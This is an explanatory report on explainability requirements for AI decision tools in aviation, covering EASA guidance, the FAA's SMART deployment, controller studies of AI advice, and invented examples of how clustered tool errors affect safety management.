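# Explainability requirements for AI decisions in aviation safety management and accident investigation

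## How does aviation manage safety, and where does AI now advise or decide?

Explainability requirements in aviation are rules about what people must be able to find out about how an AI system produced its result. These people include pilots, air traffic controllers, the engineers and officials who approve equipment, and accident investigators. Aviation has long relied on software whose behaviour an engineer can trace to a written rule. Software that learns from data contains no such written rules. This matters for safety management and accident investigation because both depend on knowing why things happened.

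### Safety management and safety investigation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards that its member states write into national law. Under its Annex 19, states must require airlines, air traffic service providers, maintenance organisations, aircraft manufacturers and some others to run a safety management system (SMS). An SMS is a formal process for finding hazards, assessing and reducing their risks, and checking that the measures work.

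Suppose pilots at an airline file several reports of approaches to one airport that are too high and too fast. The safety office records the hazard that an aircraft may run off the end of the runway. It then assesses the risk, usually on a grid of severity against likelihood. If the risk is higher than the airline tolerates, the airline acts to reduce it, for example by revising a procedure or adding simulator training. Afterwards it monitors flight data to see whether such approaches become rarer. In a further activity, called management of change, the airline applies the same reasoning before it introduces a new aircraft type, route or piece of software.

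The airline chooses a remedy based on what it believes caused the problem. The simulator session will help if the crews in this case needed practice, but not if the cause is a badly placed waypoint. The airline may then need months of flight data to notice that the training hasn't helped.

A safety investigation begins after an accident or serious incident. ICAO's Annex 13 governs it and makes preventing accidents and incidents its sole objective, while courts and prosecutors deal with blame and liability separately. The state where the accident occurred normally leads, and the operator's state and the states that registered, designed and built the aircraft may take part. Investigators use wreckage, interviews, maintenance records and recorder data to establish causes and contributing factors, then issue safety recommendations to those able to act on them. If investigators identify the wrong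 cause, their recommendations may leave the real one in place.

### From requirement to code to test

Conventional aviation software suits both practices because of how engineers must develop it. The usual standard for airborne software is DO-178C, published in Europe as ED-12C. A developer starts with what the system must do, turns that into software requirements, refines those until a programmer can write code from them, and then tests the code against the requirements. The developer must also document the links in both directions, so that each requirement leads to code and a test, and each piece of code leads back to a requirement. The developer must remove code that nobody can justify, unless someone forgot to write the requirement for it.

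The authorities decide how much of this evidence to demand based on the software's assurance level, which depends on how severe a failure could be. In DO-178C, the levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. At level A, the tests must show that each condition inside a decision in the code can change the outcome by itself.

A simple rule might sound a warning when the aircraft is below a set height and the landing gear is up. This takes one requirement, a few lines of code and a handful of tests. If the warning sounds at an odd moment, an engineer can find the lines that ran, the values they received and the requirement they came from. The software can still be wrong, because code written to a mistaken requirement will pass tests based on that requirement. But engineers can then trace the mistake to its source and correct it.

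A trained model is built differently. In supervised learning, the most common method, developers collect examples labeled with the correct answers. An algorithm compares the model's output with those answers and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the error. Even a small network with 20 inputs, one layer of 50 units and a single output has 1,101 parameters, and practical image-recognition networks have millions. No engineer chose the values of these parameters, and none can be traced to a requirement.

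Engineers can still write a requirement for the whole component ("detect an aircraft of this size at this distance") and trace the ordinary code that multiplies the numbers together. But they can no longer trace how the requirement leads to particular decisions. Testing the code line by line doesn't show this, because almost any input runs nearly all of the same lines.

In its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) kept requirements-based assurance for the system as a whole, but conceded that existing methods need "significant adaptations or changes" for the layers that depend on learning. For these layers it proposed learning assurance, which is planned evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model is robust and generalises to new data. That evidence holds only within the operational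 design domain (ODD), the declared range of conditions in which the component must work. EASA said it would at first accept no supervised-learning components at the two highest airborne assurance levels.

Learning assurance can give good grounds for believing that a model performs well across its domain, but it does not by itself explain why the model gave a particular answer.

### Explainability, explanation and faithfulness

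EASA defines AI explainability as the capability to give a person "understandable, reliable, and relevant information", in suitable detail and at a suitable time, on how an AI application produces its results. An explanation is the information a person actually gets when a system uses that capability, on one occasion or about one model.

The definition allows for very different audiences, so EASA divides them into two groups and has drafted separate objectives for each. Operational explainability is for end users, the people who use the system in operation, such as pilots and controllers. A controller may have a few seconds and need a one-line explanation. Development and post-operations explainability is for engineers, certifiers, maintainers and safety investigators. An investigator may have a year and want to know which inputs drove the output and whether a slightly different input would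 have changed it.

A third term, faithfulness, comes from machine-learning research and means the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. It is easy to overlook because an unfaithful explanation can still sound sensible. For example, a tool might reroute a flight and display "thunderstorm ahead" when there is a thunderstorm ahead, and the pilot would find the message sensible. If the model's output depended on the airline's call sign and would have been the same under a clear sky, the message is plausible and relevant but unfaithful.

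### EASA's levels of AI

How much an explanation matters depends partly on who makes the decision. The March 2024 concept paper sorted AI applications into three levels on that basis. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) described four levels, including a new Level 0 for automation that plays no part in decisions. The examples in the table are invented, and the classifications are interpretations of EASA's definitions, not EASA rulings.

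| Level | Who decides and acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: non-decisional information automation | The AI gathers or analyses information, with no direct end user and no link to a decision | A program removes duplicate entries from an archive of weather readings |
| 1: augmentation and assistance | The person decides and carries out every action | A tool suggests a heading, and the controller decides whether to issue it |
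| 2: human-AI teaming | The system may choose and carry out actions, while the person oversees it and can override it at any time | A cockpit assistant selects and tunes the next radio frequency, and the pilot can change it |
| 3: advanced automation | The system has full authority to decide and act, with remote monitoring or no human involvement | A cargo drone chooses a diversion airfield and lands there |

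EASA further splits Level 1 into 1A, where the system augments what a person perceives or works out, and 1B, where it helps the person choose between decisions or actions. The concept paper treats accountability at Levels 1 and 2 as unchanged from current practice, so the human remains answerable. That is demanding for someone who receives a recommendation without an explanation.

### What is in use in late 2026

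The most prominent system in daily use is SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories), from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs air traffic control in the United States. The FAA's *SMART One Pager* describes a planning layer that takes in airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and airspace limits, predicts traffic flows and identifies conflicts before flights depart. In June 2026 the agency gave the work to Air Space Intelligence under a 12-year contract. AVweb's *FAA Picks ASI For Air Traffic Management Software* reports that the contract also covers replacing the FAA's existing traffic-flow system, and Reuters put its value at $875 million.

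The FAA began using SMART around Washington on 21 September and extended it to all 22 en-route control centres on 10 November. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, specialists in Washington study the output and forward scheduling recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia, which passes them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to adopt them. Ortutay and Funk (2026), in *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*, report that the command centre relays them to controllers for consideration. In both accounts, the controller who handles a rerouted flight is several steps away from the people who saw the system's display. SMART would be Level 1 under EASA's definitions, but it is not obvious which of these people is the end user.

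SMART is in use nationwide while still being validated, which is awkward for management of change. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* cites a letter from House Democrats saying that the national expansion came 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. On 1 December the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told a House subcommittee that the agency was still validating the tool with airlines. When a member pressed him for the benchmarks that had shown it was ready to expand, he named none. The Democrats had written a week earlier that they had yet to receive "any substantive information" proving proper validation, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*.

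The published performance figures establish little. The FAA credits SMART with rerouting 180 flights before the expansion, saving an average of 10 minutes and about 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That comes to about 30 hours of flying over seven weeks. These are the agency's own figures, and they measure efficiency, not safety. CAPA's *US FAA Administrator* (2026) quotes Bedford as saying in May, before the FAA had chosen among three competing vendors, that all three had built digital models of US airspace that represented its workings "at about a 96% confidence level". In the quoted remarks, he did not say what the percentage measured or where the other 4% lay.

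Three days after the expansion, a communications failure forced the FAA to halt departures nationwide for more than four hours. Reporters immediately asked whether SMART was responsible. In *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, Ryan (2026) reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said SMART could not have played a part because it has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems controllers use to track and display aircraft. Officials blamed overloaded switches and routers in old telecommunications equipment, though the underlying cause was still under investigation that evening. Duffy's answer relied on SMART being separate from the controllers' systems, so nobody had to explain anything it had recommended. If SMART had been part of those systems, officials would have needed a longer explanation to rule it out.

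Airlines have used related software for longer. Air Space Intelligence says that Alaska, Delta and United use its Flyways AI platform. Michael McCormick, a former FAA airspace manager, told Ortutay and Funk that no other country has a working tool like SMART, but that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, is testing one.

Closer to the aircraft, most AI work is still in development. Rule-based software has warned controllers of predicted conflicts for decades, but it does not use a learned model to propose how to resolve them. The September EASA paper lists assistance to controllers and aircrew among the applications that industry is exploring. The agency's earlier concept paper demonstrated its guidance on several cases, including the prediction of climb and descent rates, the spacing of arrivals on final approach, and a visual landing guidance system from the company Daedalean,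 in which a neural network interprets camera images. Visual traffic detection, also in development, uses the same technique to look for other aircraft. For the cockpit, AVweb reported in September on FOR-DEC AI, a system intended to help crews compare options and spot uncertainty. It was one of ten finalists from 50 submissions in an EASA competition, which is evidence only of a demonstration.

Predictive maintenance uses sensor and usage data to estimate when a part will need attention. Airlines have bought such services for years. Some use fixed thresholds and others use learned models, so it is hard to tell from the label alone whether anyone can trace how the advice was produced. EASA still lists predictive maintenance as a use being explored, and its worked examples include scheduling corrosion inspections based on how an aircraft has flown.

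AI has also begun to enter safety management itself. EASA's list of use cases includes automatically capturing data from safety reports and classifying their risk, and another finalist in its competition analyses such reports. In the United States, the data-analysis company Palantir has confirmed an FAA contract for a safety analytics tool, according to Reyner (2026), in *FAA Eyes Palantir AI to Modernize Air Traffic Control*. Werner (2026), in *FAA Announces AI Models To Fix Its Safety And Congestion Issues*, says the aim is to find locations that cause more problems than normal, which the FAA could then address with guidance or investment. The contract and announcement are not evidence of a working system, but they mean that a model may come to influence which hazards a safety office looks at first.

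### An invented example: flight A and flight B

None of the systems above makes a good test case by itself, because SMART does not handle separation and the controller tools are mostly unfinished. The following example is invented.

An air traffic controller is monitoring two flights, A and B, cruising in en-route airspace at the same level on converging tracks. In eight minutes they will pass closer than the required 5 nautical miles. The controller expects to solve this by changing flight B's level, which would put 1,000 feet between them, but an AI tool advises the controller to turn flight A left by 20 degrees instead.

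The advice is workable. At 450 knots, flight A covers 7.5 nautical miles a minute, so a 20-degree turn moves it about 2.6 miles off its old track for each minute on the new heading. The tool uses a trained model that did well in testing. It is Level 1B in EASA's scheme, so the controller decides and issues any instruction. The screen shows the turn and the predicted distance between the aircraft after it, but not the reason for turning A or for leaving B alone.

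## Why do pilots and controllers need to know why a recommendation was made?

The controller in the example expected to change flight B's level, but the tool recommends turning flight A. Either would keep the aircraft apart. The tool may have accounted for something the controller missed, such as a third aircraft about to climb into flight B's new level. Or it may not have information that the controller has, such as a pilot's request a minute ago to turn right to avoid a storm. The controller should accept the advice in the first case and reject it in the second, but the recommendation alone doesn't show which case applies.

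### From noticing the advice to taking over

The controller first has to notice the recommendation while watching other traffic. An explanation doesn't help them notice it, and does harm if its text or shading covers part of the radar picture.

The controller judges whether the advice fits by comparing it with the traffic and with anything the pilots have said. If the tool marks the third aircraft as the cause of the turn, the controller can check that aircraft instead of searching the whole sector. But a controller who studies an explanation for a minute has used one of the eight minutes available.

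If a tool recommends turning flight A 20 degrees left, the controller can accept, change or reject the advice. Changing it is risky if the controller doesn't know its purpose. Turning the flight right instead may send it towards the aircraft that the left turn was meant to avoid. If the controller knows that the 20-degree turn is meant to produce a separation of 8 miles, and is content with 6, a smaller turn is enough.

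After accepting the recommendation, the controller still has to watch the result, return flight A to its route and take over if the tool fails. Pilots also have to manage what happens after they accept a recommendation. For example, if the crew know that a cockpit tool recommended diverting to another airport because of a thunderstorm at the destination, they know to reconsider when the storm moves off. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) lists problems that can arise when people work alongside automation, including complacency, loss of situational awareness and surprise at what the automation does next.

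None of these steps requires knowledge of the model's parameters. Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work*, reviewed 48 articles and similarly found that developers need information about how a model works internally, while end users need information about its results and behaviour. Some commands leave no time for these steps. Pilots obey a collision-avoidance system's command to climb or descend, for example, without being given a reason.

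### Over-trust, under-trust and calibrated trust

People over-trust a tool when they rely on it more than its performance justifies, and under-trust it when they rely on it less. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how well the tool performs in each situation. Automation bias is a form of over-trust in which people let a tool's output replace their own looking and thinking. They may act on wrong advice, or fail to act because no alert sounded. A controller who under-trusts a tool may ignore good advice or lose time double-checking it.

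The rate at which people accept advice can be a misleading measure of trust, because it doesn't show whether they rejected the right recommendations. Suppose a tool gives 100 recommendations, of which 10 are unsuitable. One controller rejects exactly those 10. Another rejects 10 good recommendations and accepts all the unsuitable ones. Both accept 90%, but only the first has calibrated trust. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to include unsuitable recommendations and record who rejects them.

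ECA and IFALPA's *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint position paper from European and international pilots' associations, also discusses calibrated trust. Theis and colleagues call the evidence on whether explainability increases trust inconclusive. Explainability should not always increase trust, because a good explanation of bad advice ought to reduce it. The experiments below all involved air traffic controllers, so their results may not apply to pilots.

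### Project Bluebird: controllers thinking aloud

Project Bluebird is a partnership between the University of Exeter, the Alan Turing Institute and NATS, the main British air traffic control provider. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) report the project's preliminary findings on two computer agents that issue instructions to simulated aircraft. They asked controllers to think aloud while watching the agents work.

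The first agent, Hawk, follows rules and decides only the next instruction. The second, Falcon, optimises. It looks for the most efficient plan for an aircraft entering the sector, finds the other aircraft that affect this plan and the aircraft that affect those, then plans for the whole group together.

After talking to controllers, the researchers chose two kinds of explanation. The display circled the "relevant aircraft", meaning those that limit what the selected aircraft can safely and efficiently do. For Falcon, it also drew the planned routes. Hawk doesn't produce a plan that can be drawn, so controllers had to infer what it would do next from a list of its recent instructions.

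The circles helped controllers find mistakes. Hawk marked one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it, but the speed difference was 12 knots, which a controller called "basically nothing". The controllers concluded that Hawk was too cautious about aircraft following one another. In another case, they could not understand why Hawk kept an aircraft on assigned headings when it could have gone back to its own navigation, and they regarded this as over-controlling. Falcon's plans gave them more information, but they found Falcon's behaviour harder to interpret.

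The controllers could see what an agent was doing and agree that it was safe, but still not trust it. They judged it as they would a colleague, by how well it controlled traffic. One described becoming steadily more negative as an agent repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. The display made this distrust better informed, and the distrust may have been correct.

The study was small. Procter and colleagues report themes and quotations but no participant count, and they had no comparison group without the explanations, so they cannot show that the circles and routes improved anyone's judgement. The controllers were also watching rather than controlling. Because Hawk follows rules and Falcon optimises towards stated goals, engineers can trace their decisions more easily than those of a trained model.

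### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn tested acceptance more directly by deceiving their participants. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes the experiment, which was part of the MUFASA project. Strategic conformance is how closely a tool's apparent way of solving a problem matches the user's own.

Sixteen experienced controllers resolved a series of conflicts by hand. Two weeks later they received advice that they believed came from an automated system. In fact, half of the advice replayed the controller's own earlier solution to the same conflict, and the other half replayed a colleague's different but workable solution. The researchers had disguised the traffic so that nobody recognised it. A diagram around the selected aircraft showed which headings and speeds were blocked, but the controllers received no reason for the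 recommended solution.

Controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also responded faster to their own, taking 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9. A familiar solution seems to need less explaining, since the controller can supply the reason. Westin warns that users can come to trust a tool that imitates them regardless of how well it performs.

More surprisingly, controllers rejected 64 of the 256 pieces of advice taken from their own work. They had no safety reason to, because the researchers had told them every recommendation would solve the conflict. A rejection therefore doesn't show that the advice was bad, or even that the controller would never have done the same thing.

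Controllers also accepted more of the advice as workload rose, from 57.0% in simpler traffic to 74.6% in complex traffic. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure may not have evaluated the advice fully. If so, they are least likely to examine the reason for a recommendation when the sector is busiest. The simulation ran at four times normal speed and allowed no level changes, so the response times are at best a rough guide to those in real operations.

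Westin, Borst and Hilburn then looked for the cause of the rejections. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, they studied 14 Swedish controllers to see whether people solve conflicts inconsistently, whether they are biased against automation and whether the display affects acceptance.

Nine trainees compared two versions of the diagram. One showed blocked headings only at the aircraft's current speed. The other showed them across its whole range of speeds, which made it easier to see where the conflicting aircraft was. The trainees said the second version was more cluttered but helped them understand why the tool had suggested a solution. But they accepted 26 of 36 recommendations overall, with no difference between the displays. The researchers add that even the fuller diagram showed the traffic situation and did not necessarily explain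 why the tool preferred one solution to another.

Five experienced controllers received the same kind of advice, labelled as coming from either a human or automation. They rated the "human" advice as slightly safer and more like their own, but accepted 19 of 20 recommendations across both labels. Some said afterwards that they had accepted advice they disagreed with. The group is too small to support firm conclusions about bias. The researchers also found that many controllers vary in how they solve the same conflict, which may explain the rejections in the first experiment.

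### What richer explanations changed

Later projects varied the explanation itself. Three of them, MAHALO, ARTIMATION and TAPAS, were part of SESAR, the European research programme for modernising air traffic management.

MAHALO was the largest. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports results from 32 of the 34 controllers recruited in Italy and Sweden, leaving out two because of errors in their data. Each controller saw three kinds of advice: matched to that controller, matched to the group, or optimised without regard to anyone's preferences. Each kind was shown with three levels of explanation. The lowest was a line showing the proposed heading, the next added the diagram of blocked headings and speeds, and the fullest also had a short text that included the tool's target separation.

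The researchers expected controllers to respond better to advice with more explanation. They found no statistically significant overall effect, and the trend was in the opposite direction. In one of the Italian scenarios, fuller explanations raised agreement with the group advice but lowered agreement with the personal and optimised advice.

Controllers differ in how much separation they like to leave, which seems to explain part of the result. Once the text stated the target distance, controllers could see whether it matched their own preference. In the same scenario, with the fullest explanation of the optimised advice, controllers whose usual margins were close to the tool's changed its separation by a median of zero, while those whose margins were further away changed it by a median of 2.57 nautical miles. The explanation appears to have helped controllers act on a disagreement they already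 had. That is a reasonable use of an explanation, but it doesn't show that their changes made the traffic safer.

The ARTIMATION project studied how much controllers want to see. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues) tested three displays on 11 experts, most of them instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. All the solutions came from a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidates and repeatedly selects and recombines the better ones.

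- The "black box" display showed the proposed routes, the instructions in order and the smallest distance between the aircraft.
- The heat map added green areas where an aircraft could safely go and red areas where it would meet a conflict.
- The storyboard showed the solution unfolding over time, with an alternative and the latest moment to act.

Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied a display for up to a minute, drew the solution they would give and answered questions. They reported understanding the black box better than the storyboard. All 11 experts preferred the black box because it was simple and let them decide faster. Six students also preferred it, three chose the heat map and one chose the storyboard. Participants complained that the heat map hid information on the radar screen, and that the storyboard took so long to read that a controller might lose sight of the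 rest of the sector.

These findings are weaker evidence against explanation than they look. The black box already showed the resulting separation, so the comparison was mostly between a brief account and two long ones. The experts were also used to displays like the black box. Based on recordings of their brain activity, they seemed to react more favourably to the storyboard than they reported, but the difference was not statistically significant. The performance results were participants' own ratings of whether the tool would help them work.

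TAPAS tested a task with less time pressure. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, by Valle, Lema and colleagues, describes a three-day exercise in which Spanish flow managers, who balance traffic against capacity, planned for the following day. A machine-learning model proposed delays for individual flights, and a second, simpler model imitated it to produce explanations as a decision tree.

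The flow managers found the tool useful and its explanations broadly appropriate, but said it gave too much detail about how the algorithm had reached its solution. They thought this detail might help in certification and training. For their own work, they wanted to know how a solution would affect each sector, how much delay it would save and how many flights it would involve. They were under less time pressure than controllers, so the problem was partly that the explanations gave information more useful to an engineer than to a flow manager.

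They also saw little need for explanations if the system acted more autonomously, provided it worked. They already use a Eurocontrol algorithm that assigns departure delays, and trust it without seeing how it reaches its results. For controllers, the TAPAS team built a separate tool that listed each conflict and ranked possible instructions. The team first put it on a second screen, then moved it into the radar display so controllers would not have to look away from the traffic.

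*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) draws on the MAHALO and ARTIMATION projects to recommend more explanation for tasks without tight time limits and for cases where the person and the system disagree. It concludes that transparency is not necessarily required as long as the system is effective. This is a fair reading of what controllers preferred, but a controller is there partly to judge whether the tool is effective in the current case, which its average performance cannot show.

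### Do reasons help people catch bad advice?

Regulators and designers often justify explanations as an aid to human oversight. In principle, the controller can check the reason given for a recommendation. If the tool marks an aircraft that landed ten minutes ago as relevant, the controller can reject the advice at once.

One objection to explaining recommendations is that a sensible-sounding reason may stop people from checking them. Westin, Borst and Hilburn cite earlier research finding that well-designed explanations can increase trust and acceptance while concealing the automation's errors. They also cite an experiment in which some students agreed with a diagnostic aid in most trials, although it was wrong in a fifth of them. That experiment concerned reliance on automation in general, but it shows that some people may need little persuading to accept automated advice. The five experienced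 controllers who accepted nearly every recommendation did no harm because the advice was sound, but the same habit could have led to a loss of separation if the advice had been unsafe.

The MUFASA, MAHALO and ARTIMATION projects measured acceptance, agreement and reported understanding, which would be much the same whether an explanation informed people or merely persuaded them. None of the projects was designed to test whether controllers would catch unsafe advice, so their results cannot show whether explanations help controllers do so.

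According to a summary of Borst and colleagues' *Ecological Interface Design for Fault Diagnosis of Automated Advice in ATC* (2017), controllers in an experiment received advice that could be faulty because it relied on unreliable position data. Some controllers saw explicit links between aircraft on the radar display and the blocked areas in the diagram. When traffic was complex, these links significantly improved their ability to detect and diagnose the fault.

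The two findings are compatible. The links let people trace advice back to evidence they could inspect, whereas a sentence such as "turn avoids conflicting traffic" had to be taken on trust. This suggests that an explanation improves oversight when the user can check it quickly against something independent. But if the tool and the radar display use the same faulty position, the explanation will match the screen and both will be wrong. And if the displayed reason did not produce the advice, checking it may reassure the controller without testing the real basis for the advice.

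### What aviation professionals say

EASA also surveyed aviation professionals in 2024/2025 about a series of possible uses of AI, and *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) presents the survey. Aerospace Testing International reports that average acceptance was 4.4 on a seven-point scale and that about two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one use. Their main concerns were the limits of AI performance, data protection and privacy, accountability and safety.

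Respondents strongly favoured regulation. Survey slides published by ICAO cover six of the uses, from assigning airlines to terminals to teaming with AI, and between 80.5% and 98.3% of respondents wanted each one regulated.

An average near the middle of the scale is hard to interpret, because it could come from general indifference or from strong views in both directions. The two-thirds figure is more informative, because it shows that most respondents distinguished between uses. However, respondents were judging systems from descriptions, and someone who is sceptical in a survey may accept nearly every recommendation at a busy radar screen, as the experienced Swedish controllers did in their simulation. Respondents also feared that people would lose knowledge and skills as AI took over tasks, and that loss could make it harder for people to take the tasks back.

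### The controller's five seconds

Cocchioni and colleagues suggest that when time is short, it is enough to show the separation that the advice would produce. The controller handling flights A and B already has that information. But Cocchioni and colleagues also recommend more explanation when the person and the system disagree, as they do here, because this controller had planned to change flight B's level.

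Suppose other aircraft occupy the levels just above and below flight B. The tool could circle them and add "levels blocked". The controller can confirm this on the radar screen in a few seconds and will probably accept the turn. If the levels are free and the tool recommended the turn to save fuel, it could instead display "turn saves fuel". This explanation is just as short, but the controller can infer from it that the original plan is still available. A controller with only five seconds may benefit most from knowing whether the recommendation reflects a constraint or a preference.

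Everything else can wait for a quieter moment. The table divides what the tool and its developers might provide. Its contents are an invented example, but the division follows what participants in ARTIMATION and TAPAS asked for.

| Occasion | Time available | What the controller could get |
|---|---|---|
| Advice appears | About 5 seconds | The turn, the resulting separation, and circles around any aircraft that block a level change |
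| Controller asks for more | Up to 30 seconds | What would happen if flight B changed level instead, and how long the turn can wait |
| Training | Hours | What the tool tries to optimise, the separation it aims for, the conditions it was not built for, and examples of its mistakes |
| Debriefing | Minutes to an hour | A replay of the traffic, a map of the alternatives, and a comparison with what colleagues would have done |

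Examples of a tool's mistakes can help users judge how carefully to check its recommendations. A controller who has seen the tool fail near storms has grounds to check it more carefully there and less carefully elsewhere, without reading anything extra while working. Theis and colleagues found that information about a system's limitations and possible failures can increase acceptance and trust, so developers need not fear that disclosing it will put users off.

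Two of the controllers in ARTIMATION warned that trainees who start using such a tool too early may copy its methods before developing their own. They would then have no plan for flight B to compare with the tool's advice about flight A.

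## How does an accurate but unexplained recommendation affect safety management?

The controller judges one recommendation about flight A in a few seconds. The air traffic service provider's safety office has more time, but it must decide whether the tool is safe to use across all traffic and how to handle cases where its advice is wrong.

### One condition, 800 errors

Suppose the tool gives 1,000,000 recommendations a year and 99.9% of them are acceptable. The other 1,000 would each bring two aircraft to less than 5 nautical miles apart unless the controller stepped in.

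Suppose also that 800 of these errors occur in the 2,000 cases where one of the two aircraft is climbing with the heavy fuel load of a long flight. The extra weight slows its climb, so the aircraft is still below the level at which the tool's advice would have been safe.

| Situation | Recommendations | Unacceptable | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy aircraft climbing | 2,000 | 800 | 40% |
| Everything else | 998,000 | 200 | about 0.02% |
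| All traffic | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The error rate in heavy climbs is about 2,000 times the rate elsewhere, but a routine check could easily miss this difference. A reviewer would expect only one heavy climb in a random sample of 500 recommendations, and would have a 61% chance of finding no errors.

### Naming the hazard and estimating the risk

Annex 19 defines a hazard as a condition or object that could cause or contribute to an incident or accident. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) gives the example of a 15-knot wind, which helps an aircraft when it blows straight down the runway but may be hazardous when it blows across it. The manual also warns that people often confuse hazards with their consequences.

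A safety office that knows only the tool's average accuracy can record that "the AI tool may give unsafe advice". That is true of every recommendation, so it gives controllers nothing to look for. They can recognise a more specific hazard, such as "the tool's advice assumes a normal climb when an aircraft is heavy".

The next step is to estimate the risk. Clustering affects the risk, but the office could miss this because the yearly total is 1,000 errors either way. With clustering, 800 errors a year, or more than two a day, reach the controllers who handle climbing long-haul flights. Controllers elsewhere will see a nearly perfect tool and may say so. The total also depends on how many heavy aircraft depart, which the provider does not control.

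Suppose the office rates the severity of these errors as "hazardous", a category that includes a large reduction in safety margins. Under the manual's sample risk matrix, the risk is tolerable if the office looks at the average and rates the probability of the errors as "remote". If it assesses heavy climbs separately and rates the probability as "occasional", one step higher, the risk is intolerable, and the provider must act immediately or stop the activity.

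### Choosing a remedy

The error figures don't show why the advice fails in heavy climbs, because three different faults could produce the same 800 errors. If the tool doesn't receive the aircraft's weight, engineers need to add it as an input. If the weight arrives too late, they need to repair the data feed, and retraining the model wouldn't help. If the training data contained too few heavy departures, they need to collect more and retrain the model.

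Research on flight data has a similar gap. *Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?* (2026) notes that existing models for events such as hard landings and tail strikes have favoured detecting these events over explaining their causes, although experts and pilots need the causes to design training and reduce risk. According to AVweb's *FAA Looking For AI Help With Flight Safety*, the FAA sought an AI safety analytics system that would both predict high-risk situations and help it understand the causal factors.

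Some remedies work whatever the cause. ICAO groups them into avoidance, reduction and segregation. The provider could avoid the risk by switching off the tool's advice for long-haul departures. It could also segregate the risk by having conventional software check the separation that each recommendation would produce. But if that software takes the aircraft's weight from the same late feed as the tool, the bad advice will pass the check. The provider therefore needs to know something about the cause to tell whether the check is independent.

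### What each method could find

A subgroup analysis compares error rates under different conditions. It would reveal the 40% rate if an analyst separated long-haul climbs from other traffic and someone had recorded the length of each flight. But it is hard to know which conditions to try. Twenty yes-or-no conditions can combine in 1,048,576 ways, which is more than the number of recommendations, so most combinations would contain one case or none.

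Outcome monitoring tracks what happens after the advice appears, so it can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. However, controllers remove much of the evidence when they correct bad advice. If they correct 790 of the 800 bad recommendations, only ten losses of separation remain, and counting only those would make the tool look excellent. The provider could also count rejected advice, but controllers reject good advice too. In the MUFASA experiment, they rejected a quarter of their own disguised solutions. A 40% error rate might be noticeable against that background, but a smaller cluster of errors might not.

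An explanation could expose the problem before the first error. If engineers found that the predicted climb barely changed with the aircraft's weight, they would expect errors on heavy departures and could test for them. They could also narrow down which of the three faults was present. But they would still have to count the errors to learn that the rate was 40%, and an unfaithful explanation might lead them to look in the wrong place.

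Some risks can reasonably be managed without explanations. A provider that finds the 40% rate can stop using the tool for heavy climbs without learning why it fails there. Aviation authorities already restrict activities based on their safety records. In March 2026, the FAA stopped controllers from relying on pilots to keep helicopters and airplanes apart by sight in busy airspace (Carrier Management, 2026). A year-long review of traffic data and incident reports had shown that this practice was not an adequate safeguard. Controllers must now separate the aircraft by radar, which helps regardless of why a pilot fails to see another aircraft.

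Such a restriction is also easy to justify to staff. Annex 19 requires a provider to explain why it takes particular safety actions and changes procedures. Telling staff that the tool was wrong in 40% of these cases would be enough, even if nobody could explain the model. However, the restriction covers only the condition that somebody found, so it may miss errors that arise when conditions change.

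### New routes, updates and drift

Suppose that airlines open several long-haul routes from a nearby airport, and the number of recommendations involving heavy climbs rises from 2,000 to 20,000 a year. If the total stays at a million and the error rates don't change, the number of bad recommendations will rise to about 8,200 and overall accuracy will fall to 99.2%, even though the software is the same. A provider that knew the error rate for heavy climbs could have predicted this during management of change, but one that knew only the average would have had no reason to expect it.

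When engineers update conventional software, they can trace which functions the change might affect and limit retesting to those. Retraining a model can alter all of its parameters at once, so engineers have no comparable way to limit what they retest.

An update can lower a tool's average error rate and still make it less reliable in some cases. For example, the updated tool might make 500 errors in a million recommendations, half as many as before, but 300 of them might fall among 600 cases where it used to be reliable. Controllers who had learned to check its advice on heavy climbs would then be checking the wrong cases. An explanation of how the new version differs from the old could guide testing and staff retraining. Without one, the provider has to repeat the full set of tests, including the subgroup analysis, and look for new clusters of errors.

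Drift is a gradual change in the data that a system receives or in how well it performs. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect drift after deployment. Software can easily report that the mix of aircraft types has changed since training. An explanation might show how strongly aircraft type affects the advice, and therefore whether the change matters. Without an explanation, the provider must investigate every change or wait for worse outcomes.

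### When a part comes back with no fault found

Predictive maintenance can go wrong in a way that is harder to monitor. In a hypothetical case, a learned model predicts that a hydraulic pump will fail within 50 flights. Mechanics replace the pump, but the workshop tests the old one and finds nothing wrong, a result maintenance staff call "no fault found".

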